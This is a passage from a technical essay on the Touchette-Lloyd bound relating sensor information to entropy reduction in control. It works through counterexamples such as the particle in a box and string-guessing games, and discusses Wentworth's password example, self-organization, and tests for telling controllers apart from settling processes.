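All the simulated points lay above this line, most of them not far above it, and Touchette and Lloyd call the controller nearly optimal. The simulations show how close a practical method comes to the limit and whether the approximations behind the line are good. They don't test the theorem itself, which has a proof. Touchette and Lloyd point to two of the approximations. They used −λ* as the open-loop maximum although the controller varied r somewhat, and they treated the spread of positions as exactly uniform. In his thesis, Touchette also notes that the distance from the line did not grow steadily as the sensor became coarser, which he could not explain.

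The other type of sensor added Gaussian noise of variance N to each reading. The positions then followed a bell curve of variance P, for which the theorem requires

P ≥ (e^(2λ*) − 1) · N

Here the controller did noticeably worse, with P rising in proportion to N but more steeply than the bound. Touchette and Lloyd attribute the excess to mixing. With Gaussian noise, the same value of x can produce many different readings, so the ranges of states that the controller treats differently overlap. This agrees with their result for a simple proportional controller, which also wastes information when its sensor noise is Gaussian. They could fit the simulated points by replacing λ* with a larger "effective" exponent.

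The last column of the table suggests another reason for the gap. The exponent λ* averages the stretching over the whole region in which x moves without control, but a controlled x stays close to the target, where the map stretches more. Replacing e^λ* with r − 2 raises the limit for the quantized sensor by 11% to 34%, depending on the target. For the Gaussian sensor at the third target, the smallest possible variance rises from about 1.3N to 2.2N. Part of the apparent waste of information therefore probably comes from setting the limit too low, and the controller may be closer to the best achievable performance than the published comparison suggests.

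## Which no-sensing baseline the bound needs

The open-loop maximum ranges over every starting distribution because the proof applies it to each p(x|c), not to the actual start p(x). This makes it an odd baseline. Someone who wants to know what a sensor contributes would more naturally ask how well the best blind action does from the actual start, and would hope for this inequality:

ΔH ≤ max ΔH_c + I(X;C)  (not true in general)

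The maximum here is over actions alone, with the start fixed at p(x).

Readers of Touchette and Lloyd's 2000 letter could easily come away believing this same-start version. Touchette and Lloyd define the baseline there as the maximum entropy decrease that open-loop control can obtain, without mentioning starting distributions, and their theorem about random choices compares actions from a single start. In their 2004 paper, they state that the maximum is over all input distributions, and they end the proof by warning that p(x) alone is not enough. For an example, they refer to Touchette's thesis, which has a section titled "Controlling a particle in a box: a counterexample?"

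### The particle in the box

Touchette's box has an even number of positions in a row, and a particle is equally likely to be at any of them. In a box with eight positions, H(X) is 3 bits. A piston stands in the middle. Pushing it left squeezes a particle in the left half into position 1, but a particle in the right half ends up at any of the eight positions with equal probability. Pushing it right squeezes a particle in the right half into position 8, and a particle in the left half ends up at any of the eight with equal probability.

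A sensor measures which half of the box holds the particle, giving 1 bit of information, and the controller pushes the piston towards that half. The particle always ends at position 1 or position 8, with equal probability, so the entropy falls from 3 bits to 1. A blind controller that always pushes left gets the particle to position 1 half the time and scatters it over the whole box the rest of the time. That leaves 2.22 bits of entropy, a reduction of 0.78 bits, and always pushing right does no better. The same-start inequality would therefore require 2 ≤ 0.78 + 1, which is false.

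The blind controller does badly because it pushes the piston the wrong way half the time. The sighted controller never pushes it the wrong way, so the fair comparison is with a blind controller that pushes left when the particle is certain to start in the left half. Pushing left then removes all of the entropy, which is 2 bits for four equally likely positions. With 2 bits as the baseline, the bound is 2 ≤ 2 + 1, which holds.

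For a box with N positions, Touchette's corrected baseline is log₂(N/2). The same-start version of the bound happens to hold for boxes of up to six positions but fails for all larger ones, by a margin that grows with N. With 1,024 positions, the sensor's single bit improves the reduction by about 5 bits over the best blind action from the same start.

### One bit of sensing worth three and a half

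A variant of the string-guessing game gives an even clearer failure. In the original, mild game, a wrong guess leaves the computer's five-digit string unchanged. In the variant, the harsh game, a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the 31 strings other than 00000, each with equal probability. A correct guess gives 00000 in both games.

The open-loop maximum of the harsh game is 0. Suppose a fixed guess is wrong with probability q, and let h(q) again be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The starting entropy is at most h(q) + q log₂ 31, with equality when the 31 strings that the player didn't guess are equally likely. The final entropy is exactly h(q) + q log₂ 31, because a wrong guess always spreads the output evenly over 31 strings. So no fixed guess can lower the entropy from any start. A player who guesses a string that is certain to come up achieves a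 reduction of 0, because the entropy is 0 both before and after the guess.

Now suppose the computer picks either 01101 or 10010, with equal probability. The starting entropy is 1 bit. A player who sees the first digit knows which string it is and always guesses correctly, so the output is always 00000. She has used 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy.

The best a blind player can do is guess one of the two strings every time. Half the time he is right. The other half, the output is one of 31 random strings, so the final entropy is 1 + ½ log₂ 31, or about 3.48 bits. He has added about 2.48 bits. (A guess that is neither of the two strings is always wrong and adds 3.95.) The same-start inequality would then read

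1 ≤ −2.48 + 1 = −1.48

With the correct baseline of 0, the bound is 1 ≤ 0 + 1, and the player who sees the first digit attains it with equality.

Her one bit of sensing leaves the entropy 3.48 bits lower than the best blind guess from the same start would. Most of that difference is damage avoided. In a game with n-digit strings, the difference is about 1 + n/2 bits, which grows without limit as n increases. The same-start comparison answers the practical question of how much a sensor helps in a given situation well, but the amount of information the sensor supplies sets no upper limit on the result.

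This matters for the last step of the 2000 letter's derivation. In this example, the initial correlation raises the remaining terms of the entropy balance from −2.48 to 0, so the step is valid only if the maximum covers other starts. It also matters for the efficiency η. If we take the open-loop figure in its numerator from the same start, the player who sees one digit has an efficiency of 3.48, although Touchette says that η can't exceed 1. The limit of 1 is guaranteed only if the open-loop figure is H(X) − ΔH_open^max.

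### Passwords

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, asked a closely related question in *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?* He conjectured that observing N extra bits allows a system to perform at most N extra bits of optimization, and asked for a proof or disproof.

He defines "bits of optimization" using a sender who has a randomly chosen goal, sees an observation, and then takes an action that affects some outcome. The amount of optimization is how much someone who sees only the outcome could learn about the goal, maximized over the sender's ways of choosing actions. This is a version of channel capacity, the highest rate at which a communication channel can carry information. It is not a measure of entropy reduction, since a sender who can bring about only one outcome scores zero, however low the entropy of that outcome.

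The conjecture holds in Wentworth's first example. The outcome is a bit that equals the observed bit if the action is 0 and its opposite if the action is 1. When the observed bit is a fair coin toss, a sender who can't see it has no effect on the outcome's probabilities, while one who can see it can choose the outcome. One bit of observation therefore adds one bit of optimization.

His counterexample is a channel that carries a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password; otherwise the outcome is 0. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through per message. A sender who has seen the password gets about a million bits through. Each of the 50 observed bits therefore adds about 20,000 bits of optimization, and Wentworth concluded that the conjecture is false.

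Observing a single bit can also raise the rate by many bits. Suppose a sender transmits an n-bit number, which arrives only if it is even and a hidden coin shows heads, or if it is odd and the coin shows tails. Otherwise, 0 arrives. Letting the sender see the coin raises the rate from about n/2 bits to n − 1. dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, sums up the answer to Wentworth's question as "arbitrarily many".

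None of this contradicts Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, and the difference between the two measures is only part of the reason. We can restate the password example in terms of entropy. Suppose the system consists of a random 50-bit password and a memory register with a million random bits. Entering the correct password sets the whole register to 0, entering anything else does nothing, and the password never changes.

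From this start, the best blind action is to enter some fixed guess, which removes about a billionth of a bit on average. A controller that reads the password removes a million bits using 50 bits of information. But the open-loop maximum also covers the start where the password is certain to be, say, fifty zeros, and the register is still random. From there, a blind controller that always enters fifty zeros removes a million bits too. The theorem therefore says

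1,000,000 ≤ 1,000,000 + 50

which is true but tells us almost nothing. The extra reduction is exactly zero. A controller that plainly senses, and would be useless if it didn't, gets the same score as the bowl. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants extra reduction to detect control, because locks are common and a good deal of what people and machines do with information works like a password.

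The baseline is too generous here because it lets a blind controller start where its guess is certain to be right. If we measured success by an average score instead of entropy, the baseline would always be too generous, and sensing would never add anything. Any sighted controller's average improvement in score is taken over pairs of starting states and actions, and at least one pair does as well as the average. A blind controller that always takes that pair's action, and is certain to start in that pair's state, matches or beats the sighted controller. This problem usually doesn't arise with entropy, because a system whose state is certain has no entropy left to remove. The password register is an exception because knowing the password still leaves the million bits in the register uncertain.

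### What a measured reduction certifies

Rearranged, the theorem turns an observed reduction into a minimum for the information behind it:

I(X;C) ≥ ΔH − ΔH_open^max

The right-hand side is the certified information. An observer can compute it from the system's dynamics and its initial and final entropies, without watching the controller, but it can be far below the true amount.

In the mild game with all 32 strings equally likely, the player who sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last removes 2.17 bits of entropy. The open-loop maximum is 1 bit, so the certified information is 1.17 bits, although she actually has 4 bits.

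The exact identity accounts for the missing 2.83 bits:

0.06 + 4 − 1.89 = 2.17

Of these, 1.89 bits are unused correlation, and the other 0.94 bits come from the baseline. The theorem allows for the case where every guess merges two equally likely strings, which would remove a full bit. Only one of her 16 guesses does that. When she sees 0000 and guesses 00001, the output is 00000 whether she is right or wrong. So her average compression is 1/16 of a bit, or 0.06, instead of 1.

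An observer who also records the guesses can get a tighter bound by replacing H(X') with H(X'|C), the entropy of the output given the guess. That entropy is 0.94 bits, so the certified information rises to 5 − 0.94 − 1 = 3.06 bits. But an observer who sees the controller's actions may be able to calculate the mutual information directly, and would then have little use for the theorem.

Changing the starting distribution is another way to raise the certified amount. Suppose the computer picks only from the 16 strings that end in 1. The same player now always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits of entropy. Subtracting the open-loop maximum of 1 leaves 3 certified bits. The harsh game does better still, because its open-loop maximum is 0:

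| Game | Strings the computer picks from | Open-loop maximum | Entropy reduction | Certified information | True information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | all 32 | 1 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 4 |
| Mild | the 16 that end in 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Harsh | all 32 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 4 |
| Harsh | the 16 that end in 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

I(X;C) depends on the starting distribution, so the second row certifies the player's information for strings that end in 1. Her information is the same in the first row only because she reads the same four digits, which are equally random in both cases. A different player might learn a lot about the string from one starting distribution and little from another. The method requires an experimenter who can choose the starting distribution and has some idea which ones suit the controller, so it isn't available to someone who can only watch the system run.

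No choice of start helps much when a controller wastes its information. A player who sees all five digits and inverts each one has 5 bits of information but achieves no reduction in the mild game. Subtracting the open-loop maximum gives −1, so the theorem can't be used to show that the player has any information. Touchette notes more generally that one can always design a "pathological" feedback controller that gathers information but leaves the system at least as disordered as a blind controller would.

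In the harsh game, this player is always wrong, so the output is spread over 31 strings instead of 32 and its entropy falls by 0.05 bits. No blind player can reduce it that much, because a blind guess is sometimes right when all 32 strings are equally likely. The theorem shows that she has at least 0.05 bits of information about the string. She actually has 5, but 0.05 is all that this reduction requires. A player who chooses at random among the 31 wrong strings is also always wrong, and that player's guess has only 5 − log₂ 31 ≈ 0.05 bits of information about the string. Both players produce the same output distribution, so an observer who sees only the entropies can't tell them apart.

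### Narrowing the range of starts

The baseline does not always have to cover every possible starting distribution. The proof applies the open-loop maximum only to the distributions p(x|c), so any class that contains all of them is enough. Touchette notes this in his thesis and uses the class made up of p(x) and every p(x|c). For the box with eight positions, these are the even distributions over the whole box, its left half and its right half, which give the baseline of 2 bits.

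To use Touchette's class, we need to know the distributions p(x|c), and therefore a good deal about the sensor whose information we are trying to estimate. We can avoid this by using a larger class, which contains all distributions over the states the system could have started in. This class is always sufficient because the system must be in one of those states, whatever the sensor reports. In the mild game with strings that end in 1, the class excludes 00000, so a fixed guess has nothing to merge its string with and the baseline drops from 1 bit to 0. The certified information rises from 3 bits to the true figure of 4, without any knowledge of what the player can see.

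This shortcut fails when every state is a possible start, as in the password example. It also fails for Touchette's single bit with an unreliable actuator. Neither keeping nor flipping that bit can reduce its entropy, and both usually increase it. If 0 and 1 start out equally likely, though, the entropy is already at its maximum and stays there, so the largest open-loop reduction over all starting distributions is 0.

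Suppose that the bit actually starts at 0 nine times out of ten, the sensor is perfect, the actuator fails one time in ten, and the controller always aims for 0. The final entropy is 0.47 bits, the same as the initial entropy, so the reduction is 0. The controller's information is 0.47 bits. How much of this the theorem certifies depends entirely on the class of starts:

| Starts covered by the baseline | Open-loop maximum | Certified information |
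|---|---|---|
| All distributions | 0 | 0 |
| p(x) and every p(x\|c) | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| Every p(x\|c), without p(x) | −0.47 | 0.47 |

Touchette conjectured that a controller whose actions all increase entropy cannot reach the bound, except in the trivial case where it always takes the same action. This controller does fall short with either of the baselines he used, but it reaches the bound exactly if p(x) is left out of the class.

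Leaving out p(x), however, means a controller can beat the baseline and still do worse than a blind one. The best blind action from the actual start changes the entropy by −0.21 bits, which is better than the baseline of −0.47. For "extra" to mean beyond what a blind controller could have done from the same start, p(x) has to stay in the class, and the theorem then certifies less than half of the information this controller has.

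## Self-organizing processes and the choice of what counts as the controller

Every calculation so far has started with a variable C already chosen as the controller's state, such as a signalman's switch or a player's guess. In a freezing pond, no variable has been chosen as C. The proposal excludes freezing from control if nothing in the pond counts as C, but that exclusion is justified only if there is a good reason to say that nothing does.

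### What self-organization has meant

The term "self-organization" dates from the 1940s work of the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* (Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, 2004) gives its original meaning as a system becoming more organized over time without outside agents or external programs ordering it. Researchers have since applied the term to lasers, ant colonies and economies, and *Self-organizing systems* (Gershenson, 2025) describes its use in robotics, linguistics and urbanism. Shalizi and colleagues complain that self-organization became a leading concept of nonlinear science without anyone defining it properly.

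Shalizi and colleagues reject a fall in entropy as the test for self-organization, though several researchers have used it, because low entropy and organization often don't occur together. Some materials at very low temperatures have hardly any entropy but no visible organization. Living things are clearly organized but are never in low-entropy states, and rising entropy even drives some kinds of biological self-organization.

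Von Förster (1960), in *On Self-Organizing Systems and Their Environment*, allowed that order can increase not only when entropy falls but also when the maximum possible entropy rises. Suppose a cart is equally likely to be at any of the four stations on a ring. Builders then add four more stations, but the cart keeps to the old ones. Its entropy is still 2 bits, but the maximum has risen from 2 bits to 3, so the cart's position has become more orderly relative to that maximum.

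Entropy also depends on how an observer groups the states. Gershenson and Heylighen (2003) show this in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* with a system of four states, a1, a2, b1 and b2, whose probabilities change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3.

| What the observer distinguishes | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All four states | 1.72 | 1.97 |
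| Only a from b | 1 | 0.97 |
| Only 1 from 2 | 0.72 | 1 |

The same change counts as self-organization in the second row and as its opposite in the other two. A swarm is a less artificial example. When scattered, motionless animals start moving towards a common centre, the entropy of their positions falls while the entropy of their velocities rises. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organization is a way of observing systems, not a class of systems. They credit Ashby with the view that any dynamical system can count as self-organizing if the observer is willing to call the states it settles into "organized".

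That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. Once we have decided which variable is X, its entropy either falls or it doesn't. But the example does show that we have to specify which property of a swarm we mean before we can ask whether the swarm has lost entropy, and the same is true of systems with a controller.

Shalizi and colleagues measure self-organization by a rise in "statistical complexity" rather than a fall in entropy. Statistical complexity is the least information about a system's past needed to predict its future as well as possible. They calculate it by grouping pasts that lead to the same probabilities for the future and taking the entropy of the groups. It is zero for a completely random pattern, where the past doesn't help prediction, and for a completely uniform one, where prediction needs no information. They tested the measure on 300-by-300 grids of cells.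 Each cell has one of four colours and changes to the next colour when the number of neighbours with that colour reaches a threshold. From a random start, complexity rose to a plateau at all four thresholds they tried. It ended highest at the threshold that produces rotating spirals, the pattern that looks most organized.

This is probably a better measure of organization than entropy, but it doesn't help to separate self-organization from control. For that, Shalizi and colleagues need a second condition, that outside agents don't cause all of the rise in complexity. Their grids meet this condition because they have no input. For systems with structured input, Shalizi and colleagues admit that they can't say how much of the rise the input causes. Two of them had already written, in *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata*, that one would like to divide the increase into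 a part due to the input and a part due to the system's own dynamics. Anyone who wants to credit a controller with part of an entropy reduction has to make the same division, with the controller as the source of the input.

### The argument for exclusion

For control, the division seems to follow automatically from the theorem. If a process has no controller, we can treat C as a constant, so I(X;C) = 0 and all of the reduction falls under the open-loop maximum, however large it is. Water loses about 3.8 bits of entropy per molecule when it freezes at 0 °C, because its molecules can no longer move about and turn freely. Freezing a tray of ice cubes therefore reduces the water's entropy enormously, but under the proposal none of that reduction counts as control.

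Gershenson and Heylighen give a condition for such processes, based on the sum, for each state, of the probabilities of reaching it from every state, including itself. The process can reduce entropy from at least one starting distribution if these totals differ, but from none if every total is 1. On the dial with four positions, advancing by one gives totals of 1, 1, 1 and 1, while the spring that pulls 1 to 0 and 3 to 2 gives 2, 0, 2 and 0. With the process itself as the only "action", the open-loop maximum is greater than zero exactly when the totals differ. So Touchette and Lloyd count as open-loop reduction what Gershenson and Heylighen describe as a process that allows self-organization.

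The entropy that water loses when it freezes also doesn't imply a hidden controller. The microscopic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so water can lose entropy only if the differences between its possible earlier states are preserved in something else. In a post on the Alignment Forum about optimization and thermodynamics, Daniel C lists three ways in which a system can lose entropy under such laws. It can release heat into its surroundings, an agent can measure it and store the result in memory, or an agent can use information it already has about the system. Freezing water loses entropy in the first way, by releasing heat into the air in the freezer.

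Suppose someone therefore proposes the air as the controller, with C as the detailed motion of its molecules at the start. Before the tray goes in, this motion is independent of how the water molecules are arranged, so I(X;C) is still zero and freezing still gets no credit. (The air and the water become correlated as heat flows between them, which matters when we follow a process through time instead of comparing its beginning with its end.)

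### One dial, several descriptions

The argument has a problem if we choose a variable that depends on the system's state. Suppose the four positions of our dial are equally likely at the start, and the dial always ends at position 0. Its entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.

The dial can be described without a controller. Under this description, it follows the rule x' = 0, which takes all four positions to position 0. The maximum open-loop entropy reduction is 2 bits, and the mutual information I(X;C) is 0.

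Another description has a controller that reads the position and turns the dial back by that amount:

x' = x − c (mod 4), with c = x

For any fixed c, this rule only relabels the positions, so the open-loop maximum is 0. The position can be determined exactly from the controller's setting, so I(X;C) is 2 bits. The dial still ends at 0 from every starting position, but now all of the reduction is extra reduction.

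We can also attribute the entropy reduction partly to the spring and partly to a controller. Suppose the spring pulls 1 to 0 and 3 to 2, and a controller then turns the dial back by two positions if it started at 2 or 3. The spring merges the positions in each pair, and the controller needs information about which pair the dial started in.

| Description | Open-loop maximum (bits) | I(X;C) (bits) | Total reduction (bits) | Extra reduction (bits) |
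|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dial goes to 0 by itself | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The spring merges pairs, and a controller does the rest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A controller turns the dial back by its reading | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An observer who sees only where the dial starts and ends can't tell which row is right. Touchette and Lloyd give a similar example with a single bit, noting that an action that sends both 0 and 1 to 0 needs no information, whereas their keep-or-flip controller needs a full reading of the bit to do the same. But they treat these as different systems, and don't ask how someone who found a bit that always ends at 0 could tell which system it was.

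Recording C as well doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a gauge shows the dial's position but has no effect on it, and the dial goes to 0 by itself. If we label the gauge C, then C equals x and x' equals 0 every time, as with the controller, and the joint probabilities of X, C and X' are the same. The gauge has 2 bits of information, but the open-loop maximum is also 2 bits, so the extra reduction is zero.

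The controller and the gauge differ in how they would respond to combinations of position and setting that never occur. Of the 16 possible combinations, only the four in which position and setting match occur, but the actuation channel also covers the other 12. For example, a dial at 3 and a setting of 1 would give 2 with the controller and 0 with the gauge. The open-loop maximum depends on these 12 entries, which an observer can't learn by watching the dial.

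A system that clearly has a controller can also lose credit for closed-loop entropy reduction. We usually take the room's temperature as X and the thermostat's state as C. But we could instead treat the room, thermostat and heater as one system. That system has no separate controller, and it settles near 20 degrees much as the marble settles at the bottom of the bowl. All of its entropy reduction then counts as open-loop, so an argument that excludes the pond by leaving out C also excludes the thermostat.

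### A controller and a spring

These descriptions aren't just a trick with labels, because engineers do build controllers that behave like settling processes. A proportional controller applies a correction in proportion to its estimate of how far the system is from a target. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a simple one:

X' = X − C

where X is the displacement from the target and C is the controller's estimate of X. Their sensor divides the range of X into cells of width Δ and reports the middle of the cell that contains X. If X is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width ε, and exactly ε/Δ cells fit into it, the sensor supplies

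I(X;C) = log₂(ε/Δ)

The controller then shifts every cell onto the same interval of width Δ around the target, which reduces the entropy by log₂(ε/Δ) as well. A fixed shift never changes entropy, so the open-loop maximum is 0 and the controller is optimal. For example, if a weight may be anywhere along 16 cm and the sensor's cells are 2 cm wide, the controller uses 3 bits to confine the weight to 2 cm.

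If the weight is now attached to a spring in thick oil, the spring pulls it back in proportion to its displacement, and the oil stops it from swinging past the target. The displacement shrinks by the same factor each second. Once it has shrunk to an eighth, the possible positions cover 2 cm instead of 16 cm, and the entropy has fallen by the same 3 bits. If we describe the spring as a fixed contraction, X' = X/8, it has an open-loop maximum of 3 bits and needs no information.

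Someone who could observe individual starts and finishes could tell these two devices apart. The controller brings starting points exactly 2 cm apart to the same place, while the spring moves neighbouring points closer together and keeps them in order. However, a controller with a very precise sensor and a weaker response, C = 7X/8, would move each starting point to the same place as the spring does. Its motor still only shifts the weight, so the open-loop maximum is 0 and the reduction exceeds that maximum by 3 bits.

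In this case, the closed-loop term depends on how finely the position is read, which makes no difference to the result. An exact reading of a continuous position contains unlimited information, and a reading on a grid contains more as the grid gets finer. So describing a spring as a controller guarantees only that the information is at least 3 bits.

The same choice arises in current research on control under noise. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) splits each small change in a system's state into a passive part, which would happen anyway, and a part due to the controller. It proves that the controller must receive information at least as fast as the passive dynamics would increase the system's entropy if the control stopped. In one example, heat jostles a particle in a curved energy landscape, and the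 target is at a stable point where the particle tends to stay. The paper counts the landscape's pull as passive, so the controller needs information only to hold the particle more tightly than the landscape already does.

Their bound gives two answers for our spring, depending on whether the spring's pull counts as passive or as control. Suppose molecules of warm oil keep jostling the weight, and the spring keeps the weight's position within a steady spread. If the pull is passive, the entropy isn't rising, so the bound requires no information. If the pull is control, the only passive part is the jostling, which would make the weight wander off. The bound then requires at least 1.44 bits in the time the spring takes to shrink a displacement to about 37% of its size. Each answer is correct given how it classifies the pull, and the weight moves the same way in both cases. Leighton and colleagues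 start by splitting the dynamics into passive and control parts, so their theorem can't justify the split.

### Cutting the sensor link

One possible reply is that a controller has parts that a spring doesn't. When a motor holds up a weight, a wire connects the position sensor to the motor. We can cut that wire and send the motor any signal we like, and the motor will still move the weight. A spring has no part that corresponds to the wire. If we cut the spring, we lose the pull itself as well as its dependence on displacement.

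This test fits the theorem well because cutting the wire turns a closed-loop controller into an open-loop one with the same actuation channel. It also produces combinations of controller and dial values that never occur in normal operation. If we unplug the dial's sensor, set the controller C to 1 and start the dial at 3, the dial ends at 2 if C was moving it, and at 0 if C was only a gauge.

So the reply shows that the choice between the dial's descriptions isn't arbitrary, because they make different predictions about an experiment and at most one of them is right about any particular dial. But it also creates a problem for the original proposal. Extra reduction looked attractive because it might let us identify a controller from entropies, and we now have to take the system apart before we can calculate the extra reduction.

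The Watt governor, which regulated the speed of steam engines, passes the test without any electronics. A belt from the engine spins two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows down. Here X is the engine's speed and C is the opening of the valve. To cut the link, we can take off the belt and spin the balls with a separate motor at a speed we choose. The valve still controls the steam flow, but its opening no longer depends on the engine's speed.

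Whether even the governor counts as a controller depends on which part of the machine we look at. At any given speed, gravity and friction make the balls settle at a particular angle, with no sensor measuring it. If X is the angle of the arms, the governor is a settling process like the marble in the bowl, but if X is the engine's speed, it is a controller.

Bacteria that swim towards food are also controllers by this test. *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. Leighton and colleagues model such a swimmer as an agent that moves at constant speed and controls its heading, which random turning keeps disturbing. Real bacteria use very little information, around a hundredth of a bit per second by published estimates, but it gives them a preferred direction.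 If a bacterium's tumbles had nothing to do with the concentration, it would get no closer to the food on average.

Cutting this link takes some care. *E. coli* hardly tumbles at all if its receptors are missing, so removing them changes what the swimmer does as well as what it senses. A fair test would replace the receptors' signal with one that causes equally frequent tumbles at times unrelated to the concentration. Shalizi and colleagues suggest something similar for their own problem: replace a system's structured input with statistically similar noise, and see how much the rise in complexity changes. (Such scrambling can also measure how much the information contributes, as well as whether there is a link.)

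Coupled oscillators are harder to classify. In the Kuramoto model, a standard account of synchronization, each oscillator has its own natural frequency, and each pair of connected oscillators pulls the other's phase towards its own. With N oscillators, the phase θᵢ of the i-th one changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + σ Σ Aᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the natural frequency of oscillator i, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if oscillators i and j are connected and 0 otherwise, and σ is the coupling strength. When σ exceeds a critical value, a large share of the oscillators synchronize without anything directing them.

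*Information-theoretic description of a feedback-control Kuramoto model* (Sowinski, Frank and Ghoshal, 2024) adds an agent that tries to keep the oscillators from synchronizing. The idea is loosely inspired by epileptic seizures, in which too many neurons fire together. The agent jumps from one oscillator to a randomly chosen neighbour. There it compares the oscillator's phase with the average phase of the oscillators connected to it. If the oscillator is ahead, the agent pushes it further ahead; otherwise, the agent pushes it back. In simulations with 1,000 oscillators, the oscillators needed stronger coupling to synchronize when the agent was present.

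The agent easily passes the link test because we could make it push each oscillator forwards or backwards at random. According to Sowinski and colleagues' equations, its pushes act as a steady shift away from the neighbours plus random jolts, and only the jolts would remain without the sensing.

But the agent fits the proposal badly in another way. The oscillators create the order, and the controller uses up to one bit of information per jump to work against it. If we score both by how much they reduce the entropy of the phase differences, the oscillators do well and the controller does badly. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that some controllers aim at disorder, which they call anti-control, and suggest reversing the objective for them. To do that, we must already know that the agent is a controller and what it is for.

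Sowinski and colleagues begin by separating the agent from the environment, as Leighton and colleagues do with passive and controlled parts. This separation is easy to defend in Sowinski and colleagues' model because the agent senses and pushes in separate steps. It is much less clear how to apply the test to the oscillators' effects on each other.

The Kuramoto equation can describe both fireflies that flash together and pendulum clocks that synchronize because they hang from the same beam. A firefly sees its neighbours' flashes and adjusts its own. If we cover its eyes, or show it an artificial light with a different rhythm, its flashing mechanism will still work. The clocks have no eyes, but we could attach a powerful motor to the beam and move it in a rhythm unrelated to the pendulums. The beam would still push the pendulums, but its movement would no longer depend on them. Taken literally,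 the test counts this as cutting a sensor link, which means the beam was a controller before we added the motor.

This makes the test too easy to pass, because whenever two bodies push on each other, we can in principle move one independently. A natural fix is to require the link to run mainly one way, so that the sensor barely disturbs what it measures and the action draws its power from elsewhere. The governor takes very little power from the engine to move a valve that controls a great deal of steam. A firefly's eye has no noticeable effect on the flashes it sees, and the firefly's own body powers its response. The pendulum and the beam, by contrast, push on each other with equal force through the same contact.

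The repaired test gives sensible results in all these cases, but "mainly" is a matter of degree. The test also relies on facts about energy that are not in the theorem. It could classify two systems differently because one works by light and the other by contact, even if both follow the same equation and have the same probabilities for every variable.

### Parts that sense one another

Fireflies fit Shalizi and colleagues' account of self-organization, since no outside agent sets their rhythm. They also sense each other and act on what they sense, so anyone trying to separate control from self-organization would put them in both categories.

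An example shows where the sensing enters the calculation. Suppose two fireflies, A and B, each flash at one of four times in a repeating cycle, chosen independently and with equal probability. B then watches A and shifts its flash to match, while A ignores B.

| What we take as X | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A's flash time | 2 | 2 |
| B's flash time | 2 | 2 |
| Both flash times | 4 | 2 |
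| The difference between them | 2 | 0 |

The order appears only if X includes both flash times or their difference, because neither firefly has become more predictable on its own. If C is the amount by which B shifts its flash, I(X;C) is 2 bits in each of the last two rows. A fixed shift removes no entropy, so the open-loop maximum is 0. Both bits of reduction are therefore extra reduction, and the bound holds with equality.

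If we instead treat the pair as a system with no controller, it follows a rule that sets B's time equal to A's, whatever B's time was before. The open-loop maximum is then 2 bits and the extra reduction is 0. The dial example had the same ambiguity, but here we can test which description is right by covering B's eyes. If B can still shift its flash but can't see A, the pair keeps all 4 bits of entropy, so the description with sensing is correct.

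Excluding the fireflies because the sensing happens inside the system, with no separate controller, would also exclude many ordinary controllers. A bacterium's receptors and motors belong to a single cell, and the thermostat is part of the house. Whether the fireflies counted would also depend on whether we drew the boundary around one firefly or the whole group.

A better reason is that no firefly needs to have the group's common rhythm as a goal. In a large group that adjusts in both directions, the final rhythm may be one that no individual started with. A thermostat, by contrast, has a target temperature. If control means steering towards a target, we can reasonably say that each firefly controls its own timing relative to its neighbours, but nobody controls the group's rhythm.

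However, someone who identifies control with extra entropy reduction can't use this reason. Entropy doesn't depend on which state a system ends up in, so the measure is no higher when that state is a chosen target. By this standard, B's matching of A's flash is as good a case of control as a sensor and a motor bringing a cart to station 0.

The more defensible distinction is between processes whose parts sense and respond to each other and processes whose parts only push and pull on each other. Fireflies and swarming animals would then count as systems that contain controllers, while ice and the marble would not. Coupled clocks would be borderline, but much closer to the ice. Under this distinction, control and self-organization no longer exclude each other. The idea that they do was already doubtful, because biologists and physicists use "self-organization" for both flocks and crystals.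 Anyone who wants to exclude the fireflies would have to require a target or a separate controller, and neither the entropy reduction nor the mutual information can show whether a system meets that requirement.

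## Control that does not sense

A test for control can also fail by excluding real control. The extra-reduction test excludes every blind controller by definition. This is harder to accept for a blind controller that has to carry out a long plan in which every step matters than for a hand brake, where the loss may seem small because pulling the brake takes no skill.

### Nine presses of two buttons

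Suppose our four-position dial has two buttons. Button a advances the dial by one position, with 3 going round to 0. Button b moves the dial from 3 to 0 and does nothing at the other positions. Computer scientists call a machine like this a finite automaton because it has a finite number of states, and each input takes each state to one next state.

The dial is equally likely to start at any position, nobody can see it, and we want it at 0. Pressing the buttons in the order b aaa b aaa b always gets it there.

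| Presses | Probability of 0, 1, 2, 3 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 |
| b | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1.5 |
| aaa | 1/4, 1/4, 0, 1/2 | 1.5 |
| b | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | 0.81 |
| aaa | 1/4, 0, 0, 3/4 | 0.81 |
| b | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

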